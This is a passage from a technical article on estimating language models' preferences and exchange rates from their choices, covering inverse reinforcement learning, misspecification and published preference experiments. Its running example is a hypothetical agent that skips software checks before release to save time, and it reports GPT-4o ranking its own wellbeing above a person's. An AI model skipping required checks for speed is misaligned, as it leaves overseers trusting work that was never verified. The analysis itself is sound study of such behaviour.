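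Chance adds another ambiguity. The checking agent might lose 2.0 whenever a fault occurs, or 0.2 whenever it skips, fault or no fault. The expected loss is 0.2 either way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for softmax agents there is nothing else to worry about: two reward functions produce the same policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and by this kind of reshuffling among possible outcomes. (They assume the temperature is known.)

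The ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because all of these reward functions rank every possible policy in the same order. When the environment changes, agents with different reward functions can choose differently. If a colleague begins catching half of the skipped checks and running them before release, the skip-averse agent still skips 55% of the time, but the release-averse agent now expects to lose only 0.5 and skips 67% of the time. If instead the fault rate rises from 10% to 50%, then for an 8-minute offer, an agent that loses 2.0 per fault skips 23% of the time, and one that loses a flat 0.2 skips 40%.

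Skalse and Abate also proved that even a tiny change in the environment can make an inferred reward function as wrong as their measure allows. For example, suppose a fault gives a reward of −2,000 and the absence of a fault gives 222. At a fault rate of 10%, the expected loss is 0.2, the same as before, but at 11% it is over 22. No choice made at the 10% rate rules this reward function out. We rule it out because we believe nobody has such preferences, which is reasonable but didn't come from the data.

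### What a second environment adds

If different reward functions make different predictions after a change, we can watch the agent before and after one. Let x be the agent's utility from a fault and y its utility from getting away without one. After we subtract the known −0.2 for the 8-minute trade itself, the log-odds at fault rates of 10% and 50% give

0.1x + 0.9y = −0.2

0.5x + 0.5y = −1.0

The only solution is x = −2 and y = 0, so the agent loses 2.0 per fault.

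Cao and colleagues proved more generally that we can recover a reward function up to an added constant if we see softmax policies for it in two environments that differ enough, or under two discount factors. A second discount factor helps because it gives later consequences a different weight. At γ = 0.8, the release-averse agent's discounted utility for release is −0.8 and it skips 60% of the time, while the skip-averse agent stays at 55%. For a trained agent, changing the environment is usually easier than changing the discount factor, which probably requires retraining and so may also change the agent's utility.

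A single environment with a deadline can be enough to identify an agent's rewards. Near the deadline there is less future to consider, so the agent's choices depend more on immediate rewards. If the episode ends before release, the release-averse agent never faces the consequences of skipping, and it skips 77% of the time. For the general case, Cao and colleagues require that rewards don't depend on the time step, that we know the agent's reward at the end, and that its actions lead to sufficiently varied states.

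Some second environments don't help us identify an agent's reward function. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how this happens. If shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same new reward function, then both the old and new functions fit all the choices we observed.

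Other comparisons are useful only in theory. Suppose we compare fault rates of 10% and 11%, and our estimate of the log-odds of skipping at 11% is off by 0.02, or about half a percentage point in the skip rate. The inferred disutility of a fault could then be 3.8 instead of 2.0. Measuring a skip rate that precisely takes around 10,000 choices. With fault rates of 10% and 50%, the same error would move the estimate only to about 2.05.

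### When the model of the agent is wrong

All of this assumes that the agent follows the softmax. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) studied what happens when a researcher fits one choice rule to an agent that follows another. They assumed unlimited data and judged the inferred reward function by two standards. The stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward function, while the weaker requires only that both have the same best policies.

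| What the researcher gets wrong | Ranking of policies guaranteed | Best policies guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | yes | yes |
| The choice rule, but the best action is always the likeliest | no | yes |
| The choice rule, and the best action is sometimes not the likeliest | no | no |
| Discount factor | no | no |
| What the actions lead to | no | no |

A wrong temperature is harmless because it scales all the weights by the same factor, which keeps the policies in the same order. If the true temperature is 0.5 and the researcher assumes 1, for example, the estimated weights are all doubled. An agent that strongly defaults to running checks belongs in the third row, since it may usually run a check even when skipping is the better choice.

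Researchers who assume that the agent always picks the best action have no guarantee if that assumption is even slightly wrong. This is an argument for using the softmax, even for agents that rarely make mistakes.

The guarantee in the second row covers only the situations in the data. Suppose an epsilon-greedy agent skips 5% of the time for 8 minutes and 95% of the time for 15. A softmax fitted to those two menus identifies the better option in both. But it puts the exchange rate at 11.5 minutes and predicts that the agent will skip about 40% of the time for 11 minutes, when the agent actually does so 95% of the time.

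The last two rows are the worrying ones. The result for the discount factor surprised Skalse and Abate, since people tend to choose it somewhat arbitrarily and it is often hard to tell which one an agent's policy reflects. Their 2023 paper did not settle whether a small error in the discount factor might cause only a small error in the reward function. In their 2024 paper, they proved that it can cause a large one, as can small errors about what actions lead to and small errors in the observed policy.

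These results may matter less for a real agent, because they are worst cases over every conceivable reward function, including ones like the 2,000-point fault. The proof about small errors in the policy relies on agents that are nearly indifferent to everything, for which choice probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9% indicate opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate suggest excluding such agents, and they acknowledge that the negative results may not hold once we restrict the possible reward functions. For example, a wrong discount factor does no damage if only one kind of event carries any reward. A utility function with two weights, one for minutes and one for checks, is a strong restriction that probably rules out most of the worst cases, but it also rules out the agent's true utility function if the agent cares about a third thing.

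### Options the agent never had

To fit a softmax, a researcher has to know which options the agent was choosing among. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

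Something similar can easily happen with the checking agent. Suppose it can save 12 minutes by skipping a check, and it skips 55% of the time. The researcher believes it could also have run an equally thorough quick check that saves 10 minutes, but that tool was missing from the agent's environment. To the researcher, the agent seems to have rejected the quick check every time. Fitting a softmax to these choices gives both weights the wrong sign. The weight on time saved must be negative to account for the agent never choosing the quick check, and the weight on skipping must then be positive to account for how often it skips.

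Freedman and colleagues measured such errors in simulated grid worlds, where a person demonstrates a route and a robot infers how the person feels about lava and about time. They scored the robot's resulting behaviour by the person's true reward function and compared that with the score it would have achieved had it known the person's real options. In most runs the mistake didn't change the robot's behaviour. The large losses came when the robot's list of options included a route better than any the person really had and also left out some of the person's real routes. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the list included all of the real options plus some imaginary ones. In the worst of these cases, the person's choice was the worst route on the robot's list, so the robot inferred the opposite of the person's true preferences.

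They suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. This suits a robot that sees a single demonstration and doesn't know what the person could have done. With many choices from a softmax agent, assuming too few seems better. Because of independence of irrelevant alternatives, leaving out a real option wastes data but doesn't bias the fit. Adding an imaginary option, like the quick check, does bias it. An AI agent's logs are worth reading because they often record which tools were available.

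### Can preferences be separated from irrationality?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) raises a more general objection. It divides an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. We observe only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

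The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour. In a less contrived example, the checking agent has weights of −0.1 and −1.0 instead of 0.1 and 1.0, so it prefers to waste time and skip checks. Its softmax temperature also has the opposite sign, so it favours options with lower utility. The two changes cancel, and every choice probability stays the same. New environments don't help distinguish this agent from the original, because their choice probabilities match there too.

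Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler theories doesn't rule out the backwards agent either. They measure a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few extra symbols, so the backwards theory is about as simple as the sensible one. Some absurd theories are close to the simplest possible, because any theory that reproduces the behaviour has to contain about as much information as the behaviour itself, and "the agent wants nothing and just does this" contains hardly anything more. They also argue, less formally, that the theory a person would find reasonable is longer, because it has to specify which actions count as mistakes and how serious they are.

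Some of this ambiguity doesn't matter for prediction. If two theories give the same probabilities in every situation, we can use either one to forecast the agent's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann start with an observer who can already predict every action and wants to know the agent's goals. But we usually see only some of the agent's behaviour, and theories that agree on that behaviour can disagree elsewhere. A theory that only restates the observed choices gives no forecast for an offer we haven't tried.

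Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions that observation can't supply, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and point out that people must share some, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. The softmax with a positive temperature is one such assumption. It makes better options more likely to be chosen, which rules out the backwards agent. Less rigid assumptions are possible, and researchers can fit preferences and errors together if they make some assumption about how the errors arise. Learning the planner from data has been harder. Skalse and Abate cite a study by Shah and colleagues that learned the planner and the reward function in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties.

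An agent that skips too many checks may value them too little, or it may value them highly but lose track of them in a long task. We could add a reminder to its instructions and see whether it skips fewer checks. This would distinguish the two explanations only if the reminder affects the agent's memory and not how much it values checks, and we can't determine that from its choices alone.

### If any behaviour maximises some utility function

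A related objection is that calling an agent a utility maximiser has no content, because everything is one. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* gives the standard construction, a utility function that, for any history of events, assigns 1 to the action the agent would take next and 0 to every other action. Any agent perfectly maximises the function built this way from its own behaviour, even a robot that only twitches.

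The softmax has the same weakness if we may choose new values for each menu. It can reproduce any set of nonzero choice probabilities exactly if each option has a value of T × ln P, where P is the option's probability and T is the softmax temperature. No behaviour could then count against the model, and it could not predict choices from the next menu.

The objection is right about utility functions in general, so we need to make a narrower claim. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that the claim that an agent maximizes utility has more content if utility depends on the state of the world at a given time rather than on the whole history, though such functions can't express everything we might care about. For the checking agent, we could claim that value is a weighted sum of minutes saved and checks skipped, and that the two weights and the temperature are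 the same in every menu. The wording of the offer, the order of the options and the agent's earlier choices then must not matter. This excludes the twitching robot and the language models that booked whichever hotel was listed first. Measures of how goal-directed an agent is depend on a similar restriction.

The third menu, with 24 minutes for two checks, tests this claim, because the two menus at the start of this section have already fixed the weights, and those weights predict a skip rate of 60%. The first two menus could not test it, because they gave two equations for two unknowns, and almost any pair of skip rates would have produced some exchange rate. If the agent skips 80% of the time on the third menu, the claim is false, though the agent might still be maximising something. Perhaps a second skipped check lowers its utility less than the first, and we could add a third weight to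 allow for that. The new model would fit all three menus, so we would need a fourth to test it.

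## Running choice experiments and fitting exchange rates

So far we have known the checking agent's skip rates exactly. A researcher has only counts, such as 45 skips in 100 answers, and has to allow for chance when estimating the weights from them. Most studies of language models collect these counts by elicitation, asking the agent to choose between described options. Watching the agent at work would be more realistic, but writing the options lets the researcher control which trade-offs the agent faces and how often.

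### Designing the menus

The researcher picks a few attributes, such as minutes saved and checks skipped, and several levels of each. Useful menus force a trade-off, such as saving more minutes by skipping more checks. If one option is both faster and safer, almost any agent takes it, so the researcher learns little about how many minutes a check is worth. A few such menus are still worth including because they help estimate the lapse rate.

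The attributes also have to vary independently. Suppose the larger time savings always come with checks on more important parts of the software. An agent that cares about importance will then seem to care less about time than it does, and more data of the same kind won't correct this. Experimenters usually avoid the problem by listing every combination of attribute levels and drawing menus from the list at random.

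Language models often favour an option because of its position. Suppose the checking agent adds 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first, and every menu offers to skip one check and lists that option first. The fitted weight on a check will be 0.5 instead of 1.0, and the exchange rate will be 5 minutes. Asking each question in both orders fixes this. The researcher can then either add a constant for position to the model or pool the answers. Pooling leaves the point of indifference unchanged but flattens the choice curve around it. If the log-odds of an option are 1 and its position adds or subtracts 3, the agent picks it 98% of the time in one order and 12% in the other. The pooled rate is 55%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.2.

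Most prompts tell the model to answer with only "A" or "B". For models that reason before answering, *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a prompt that invites reasoning and requires the last line to follow a fixed format, so that a script can extract the letter.

### Fitting the weights

Maximum likelihood means choosing the weights that make the observed answers as probable as possible. Suppose the agent skips one check 45 times out of 100 for 8 minutes and 62 times out of 100 for 15 minutes. With a again for the weight on a minute and b for the weight on a check, the softmax probability of skipping for m minutes is P(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a × m)). The logarithm of the probability of all 200 answers is, apart from a constant,

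45 ln P(8) + 55 ln(1 − P(8)) + 62 ln P(15) + 38 ln(1 − P(15))

A computer adjusts a and b until this number stops rising. At the peak, the model's expected totals equal the observed ones, which here are 107 checks skipped and 45 × 8 + 62 × 15 = 1,290 minutes saved. The fit gives a = 0.099 and b = 0.99, so the exchange rate is b/a = 10.0 minutes per check. With more menus than weights, the model can no longer match every skip rate, but it still matches the totals.

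### How many answers are enough

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For log-odds estimated from n independent answers with skip probability p, it is about 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)). With 100 answers per menu, the standard error is 0.201 for the 8-minute menu and 0.206 for the 15-minute menu. The standard error of the difference between the two log-odds is √(0.201² + 0.206²) = 0.288. The menus differ by seven minutes, so the weight per minute is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.288 / 7, or about 0.04. With 10,000 answers per menu, the standard error falls to 0.004, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers.

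The exchange rate is a ratio, so it is hard to estimate precisely when its denominator is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval for it includes every offer at which the estimated value gap is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. With 100 answers at each menu, the interval runs from 1.6 to 13.2 minutes. The lower end is so low because the data don't quite rule out an agent that skips slightly more than half the time at both offers, and such an agent could be indifferent at a much lower offer. With 10,000 answers at each menu, the interval is 9.7 to 10.3 minutes.

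Better menus can partly substitute for more answers. If the researcher still collects 200 answers but uses offers of 0 and 20 minutes, the standard error of the weight per minute falls to 0.016 and the interval for the exchange rate narrows to 6.7–13.3 minutes. Making the offers more extreme eventually stops helping, because once the agent almost always gives the same answer, each answer provides little information.

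None of these figures include the effect of question wording. Suppose each wording shifts the log-odds at a menu up or down by about 0.3. With one wording per menu, the standard error of the weight per minute is at least 0.06, however many answers the researcher collects. Spreading 10,000 answers at each menu over 100 wordings reduces it to about 0.007. Reading the choice probability from a model's logits, where they are available, removes the need to sample answers but doesn't reduce the error from wording.

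### Utilities for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked 23 language models to compare outcomes as different as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. In each question, they described two outcomes as observations about the world and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer. They collected ten answers for each order of the two outcomes, at decoding temperature 1, and pooled them.

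Their model is a version of Thurstone's. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and its own amount of noise σ(x), and the probability of preferring x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The outcomes have no attributes here, so 500 outcomes need 1,000 fitted numbers. Asking about all 124,750 pairs would have been expensive, so the researchers started with a random set of pairs, then kept adding pairs whose outcomes had close fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, up to 8,965 pairs. Asking about every pair is feasible for a smaller set. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, with ten answers per pair.

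Mazeika and colleagues tested the fit on held-out pairs, meaning pairs they had not used for fitting. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities identified the more frequently chosen outcome in 92.0% of these pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answers at random. Across models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that the researchers used as a stand-in for model size. Preference cycles became rarer as models grew and fell below 1% of sampled triples for the largest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) later reported similar fits, with accuracy above 85% in all 28 cases, and also examines whether such utilities affect a model's other behaviour.

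This is good evidence that the answers have a consistent order. But many random pairs are easy to predict, like the asteroid against the kayak. An exchange rate depends on pairs of outcomes that are nearly equal in value, and a model can score high over all pairs and still predict these poorly.

### Ten lives for one

To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues needed a further step. They elicited utilities for different quantities of the same good, such as various numbers of lives saved in one country, and fitted a curve to each good X:

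U(N units of X) = a(X) × ln N + b(X)

Under this curve, every doubling of the quantity adds the same amount of utility. Two quantities are worth the same when their utilities are equal. If two goods share the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is exp((difference in b) / a). For example, with a slope of 0.5, a difference of 1.15 in b means a rate of 10 to 1. An error of 0.2 in that difference would multiply or divide the rate by about 1.5. At a slope of 0.25, the same error would change the rate by a factor of about 2.2, so flatter curves give less reliable rates. If the slopes differ, the rate also depends on the quantity.

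The researchers calculated that GPT-4o's exchange rate was about 10 lives in the United States for 1 life in Japan. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The curves usually fitted well, and the researchers left out the cases where they didn't. This was sensible because a poorly fitting curve gives a meaningless rate, but it means the published rates cover only the cases where the method worked.

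The lives result drew a lot of criticism online. One objection was that fitted curves alone don't justify a claim about trading ten lives for one, and that it is unclear which decisions the claim predicts. Another was that the question asks about news, which can imply other facts. Hearing that an American has survived malaria is partly bad news, because malaria is rare in the United States and the case may mean there is an outbreak. The researchers replied that their question mentioned terminal illness, which exists everywhere, and that adding "who would otherwise die" hardly changed the utilities. In the paper, they acknowledge a related problem, which is that each model can assume its own baseline. A model that assumes cancer has already been cured might assign little utility to the news of a cure.

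When the critic who gave the malaria example had earlier reworded the question so that the model had to choose which of the two events would happen, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between countries. The researchers reported that the rates moved much closer to 1 when a model reasoned before answering, and they agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. So the ten-to-one figure is probably a fair summary of GPT-4o's quick answers to one kind of question, but a poor forecast of what an agent would do if it had time to think about a real rescue.

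Results can also depend on whether the model is forced to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compares a four-point scale, on which GPT-4o had to favour one country's lives, with a five-point scale that had a neutral midpoint. GPT-4o ranked the countries on the four-point scale but consistently valued all lives equally on the five-point scale. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could give a neutral answer ("equal preference" or "depends") to questions about their stated preferences, and they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

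Mazeika and colleagues argue that forced choices can reveal indifference. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked option A in both orders, so pooling the two orders gives the money and the car 50% each. When they changed the sum to $10,000 or $1,000, the model made a definite choice. Pooling the orders also improved held-out accuracy across a wide range of models.

This is a reasonable defence against the objection that forced choice creates preferences that weren't there. If GPT-4o were indifferent between nationalities, pooling would have produced an exchange rate close to 1. However, a model may lean slightly one way and also hold that lives are equal, and a two-option question records only the lean. Which of these matters depends on the options the agent will have. If it can decline or ask its user, the choice model needs to include those options.

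The same paper measures a trade-off more directly. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a larger or smaller sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices and found the delayed sum at which the model was indifferent. As in the checking example, both objectives appear in every menu, and the exchange rate comes from choices at rates above and below it.

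### What a hotel room's features are worth

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) described Hong Kong hotel rooms by seven attributes, including price, which they took from an earlier study of guests by Masiero and colleagues. The attributes combine into 480 different rooms, which the researchers paired at random into 240 menus. Each model had to book one room from each pair for a user about whom it had no information.

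The fitted model is a multinomial logit, the economists' name for the softmax with weighted attributes, with a constant for position. Willingness to pay is the exchange rate between a feature and money. In one fit for GPT-4o, the weight was 3.72 for club access and −3.12 for price, each per standard deviation of the attribute. The standard deviation is 0.5 for club access, which a room either has or lacks, and about HK$566 for price. Access is worth 3.72 / 0.5 = 7.44 units of utility, and a Hong Kong dollar is worth 3.12 / 566 = 0.0055. The willingness to pay for access is the ratio of the two, about HK$1,350 a night.

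The table gives willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars. The first number in each cell is from the original option order and the second is from the swapped order.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
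| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| One floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |

The choices of all three models imply a much higher price for club access than the guests' choices do, and a much lower one for the view. The large differences are stable enough to be useful, but the small values are less stable. GPT-4o's value for the view tripled when the order changed, and the original value came from a weight that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Some of that change is probably chance, because there were only 240 answers.

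Reusens and colleagues measured fit by how much the weights improved the log-likelihood over a model with only a constant, as a share of the largest possible improvement. This share averaged 0.92 for Gemini, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for Llama. They calculated it on the same choices they used to fit the weights and held none out to test prediction, because their aim was to explain the choices. A new set of 240 pairs gave exchange rates similar to the original ones for Gemini and less similar for the other models.

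The description of a feature strongly affected willingness to pay for it. The original prompt explained that club access included breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers cut this explanation, Llama's willingness to pay for access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Adding famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view nearly doubled Gemini's willingness to pay for the view and more than quadrupled that of the other two models. A hotel could exploit this in its listing. The attribute in the choice model is the feature as described, so an exchange rate measured with one description may not hold for another.

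The researchers also tried four smaller models, but excluded them because they mostly chose by position, fitted badly or seemed to prefer higher prices. The method failed for Gemini when the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, because price alone predicted every choice. The likelihood then keeps rising as the weight on price grows, so that weight has no best estimate.

The opposite happened when the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying for everything. Gemini's willingness to pay for club access was estimated at HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room in the study. Price probably had almost no effect on its choices, and dividing by a price weight near zero gives an enormous ratio. No menu offered a trade close to that size, since two rooms never differed by more than HK$1,600. It would be better to report that price had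 little influence within the range on offer.

### Honesty, kindness and reputation

Some objectives have no natural numerical measure. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied what a model would say to somebody whose cake, poem or presentation deserved between one and five stars. The model chose from four descriptive words and their negations, such as "not amazing", and the researchers shuffled these eight phrases for every question.

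They used a softmax model that psychologists had developed for polite speech in people. A phrase's utility is a weighted sum of three parts:

- informational utility, the logarithm of the probability that a listener would give the true rating after hearing the phrase;
- social utility, the number of stars the listener would expect after hearing it;
- presentational utility, the logarithm of the probability that the listener would infer the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project.

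The weights add up to 1, and a separate precision α multiplies the weighted total. This constraint fixes the scale of the weights, which choices alone can't determine.

This example leaves out the weight on presentation. Suppose a speaker is describing a one-star cake. "Terrible" would lead the listener to give one star a probability of 0.8 and to expect 1.2 stars, while "not amazing" would lead to a probability of 0.3 and an expectation of 2.3 stars. Compared with "terrible", "not amazing" loses 0.98 in informational utility and gains 1.1 in social utility. With α at 4, the speaker chooses "not amazing" 19% of the time if the weights are 0.7 on information and 0.3 on kindness, and 74% of the time if they are 0.4 and 0.6. The ratio of the weights is again an exchange rate. At 0.7 and 0.3, the speaker will cut the listener's probability of the true rating by about a third to raise the listener's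 expectation by one star.

The listener's inferences depend on what the words mean to the model, so Murthy and colleagues measured those meanings separately. They asked yes-or-no questions about whether a speaker with a given opinion thought the cake was, for example, "terrible", and collected 52 answers for each combination of phrase and rating. They then estimated the weights by Bayesian inference, which gives a probability distribution over possible weights instead of a single best set.

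Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had average α values well above 1, between 3.5 and 6.2, so the fitted utilities influenced their choices. The balance that the speaker wanted to project, on a scale from 0 (kind) to 1 (informative), was about 0.2 higher for models with a small reasoning budget than for models with none. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the models' weights in interpretable ways, and by more than the same goals shift people's weights.

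The researchers also followed two smaller open models through training on human or AI feedback. Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. A dataset that rewarded truthfulness and following instructions produced a higher weight on information than one that emphasised harmlessness, but the differences between the two original models persisted with either dataset.

The fit also predicted held-out data with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly drawn weights, which are a weak baseline. Comparing the fit with a simpler model, perhaps one without the presentational part, would better test whether all three weights are needed. The weights also depend on units. The study of people used ratings from zero to three hearts, so a unit of social utility was one heart instead of one star. Differences between the weights of people and models may partly reflect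 these different scales.

### What the random term stands for

All three studies fit a model with a random term, but the randomness comes from different sources. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question 20 times, so their random term covers variation between repeated answers and between the two orders of the options. Changing the decoding temperature hardly affected the average utilities they fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The utilities at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99.

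Murthy and colleagues averaged a model's answers over 13 situations and 10 combinations of names. A model that always gave the answer "not amazing" for cakes and "bad" for poems would therefore appear to choose randomly between the two. They converted the averages into counts by multiplying by 104, the number of data points in the part of the data they used for fitting. Multiplying by 1,040 instead would have made their uncertainty intervals about three times narrower without adding any information.

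Reusens and colleagues set the decoding temperature to 0, at which a model always outputs its most likely token, so repeated answers are essentially identical. They still fit a model of random choice, and interpret its random term as everything about a menu that the weighted sum leaves out, such as a particular liking for rooms that combine a high floor with a view. This is close to McFadden's interpretation. As a check, they ran the experiment ten times at a decoding temperature of 0.7. The exchange rates were similar overall and varied most for Llama.

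At decoding temperature 0, repeating a question adds no information, but it can make the estimates look more precise than they are. Suppose a researcher asks the checking agent about 100 different checks at each of the two offers, and it skips 45 of them when offered 8 minutes and 62 when offered 15. The fit is the same as before, with a standard error of about 0.04 on the weight per minute. The choice temperature now reflects how much the checks differ in ways that the model leaves out, such as their importance. If the researcher asks every question 100 times, there will be 10,000 answers at each offer, and standard software will report an error of 0.004, although the real error is still 0.04. The researcher can avoid this mistake by resampling whole menus instead of single answers when estimating the error.

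For a new check of the same kind and an offer of 8 minutes, the best forecast is a 45% chance that the agent skips it. If the agent has already answered a question about the check in the same words, the best forecast is that it will repeat its answer.

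## Testing whether one fixed utility fits the choices

Fitting software returns weights for any set of choices, even those of an agent that picks at random or always takes the first option listed. These weights can predict choices from a new menu only if they also apply there. Researchers can check this in several ways, most of which economists first used on people.

| Test | What the checking agent should do | What failure means for prediction |
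|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If it prefers plan A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | The fit names the wrong favourite for some pairs |
| Dominance | Prefer 12 minutes for skipping one check to 8 minutes for skipping the same check | A weight has the wrong sign, or the agent misreads menus |
| Identical options | Pick each of two identical offers half the time | Forecasts also need the order and labels of the options |
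| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two offers when a third joins them | Odds from small menus don't carry over to larger ones |
| Held-out prediction | Choose from new menus as the fitted weights predict | The value formula is wrong, or the fit has picked up chance patterns |
| Calibration | Skip in about 70% of the cases where the forecast is 70% | The favourites may be right, but the expected number of skipped checks is wrong |

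### Transitivity

When an agent's choices are partly random, transitivity has several versions, some stricter than others. Suppose the checking agent compares three plans two at a time, and picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. How often it should pick A over C depends on the choice model.

| Model of the agent | A over C |
|---|---|
| Softmax with fixed values | 84% |
| Fixed values plus independent noise with the same distribution for every option | at least 70% |
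| One ranking, which the agent follows at least half the time for every pair | at least 50% |
| Several rankings, one of which the agent draws at random for each choice | at least 40% |

Under the softmax the odds multiply, so the predicted odds of choosing A over C are 7/3 times 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. In the last row, 70% of the draws put A above B and 70% put B above C, so at least 40% must do both and therefore put A above C. If we observed A chosen over C 75% of the time, the softmax forecast would be 9 points too high but would still correctly predict that A is chosen more often. If we observed 45%, no single ranking would fit, though a mixture still could.

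In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on five language models. Each question described two acts, each violating a different one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or care for people's physical wellbeing, and asked which was worse. The researchers wrote six sets of the 21 possible pairs of principles, at different levels of severity, and presented each set in both orders, which gave 60 sets of answers across the five models. They read the choice probabilities from the first token of each answer.

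The majority choices formed a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets (60%), whereas coin flips would produce one in about 0.2% of sets. But the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings. The mixture condition is strict when choices are nearly deterministic, because a model that makes the same choice 99% of the time on two of the pairs in the example above must do so at least 98% of the time on the third.

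Reversing the order of the two acts had a larger effect, changing the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm worst in one order and second least bad in the other. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models had a clean ranking. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual sets.

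This complicates the usual advice to ask each question in both orders and pool the answers. If reversing the order reverses the preference, the pooled probability is right only on average over both orders, so a forecast for a particular prompt has to account for its order. Differences between severity levels are easier to reconcile with one fixed utility, because the acts themselves differed.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the second row of the table. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 jokes, 50 US cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life, and 50 people whom a runaway car might hit. In nearly every case, violations were larger than a single set of values with equal noise could explain, and they remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would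 sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman before the athlete.

Choices that rule out equal noise can still fit a model with one ranking. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model that gives each outcome its own amount of noise. If C's value fluctuates a lot, an agent can almost always pick A over B but pick A over C only 65% of the time, without any cycle. But that model can't fit a cycle like the athlete's either.

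### Portfolio choices by twelve language models

Buchanan and Foster ran the most thorough set of tests so far. When a model answers with one letter, its logits serve as the values, so the softmax always fits the choices within a single prompt. But the logits may not reflect the options themselves, in which case a portfolio's value could change when it moves from A to B or when options are added to the menu.

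The researchers asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return of 2–18% and a standard deviation of 10–55%. They read the logits directly for seven open-weight models and mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers for five proprietary ones. They presented each menu twice, with the labels swapped the second time, and took half the difference between the two log-odds to cancel any fixed advantage from position.

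All twelve models passed the dominance test on every menu, favouring the portfolio with the higher return and lower risk. The test is easy to pass because it only requires the model to be more likely to choose the better portfolio. The table gives the other main results. The transitivity score is the share of triples without a cycle, among those where the first two comparisons imply an answer to the third. Random preferences would score about 0.5.

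| Model | Identical options | Transitivity | Independence | Scale κ | Risk aversion β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
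| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
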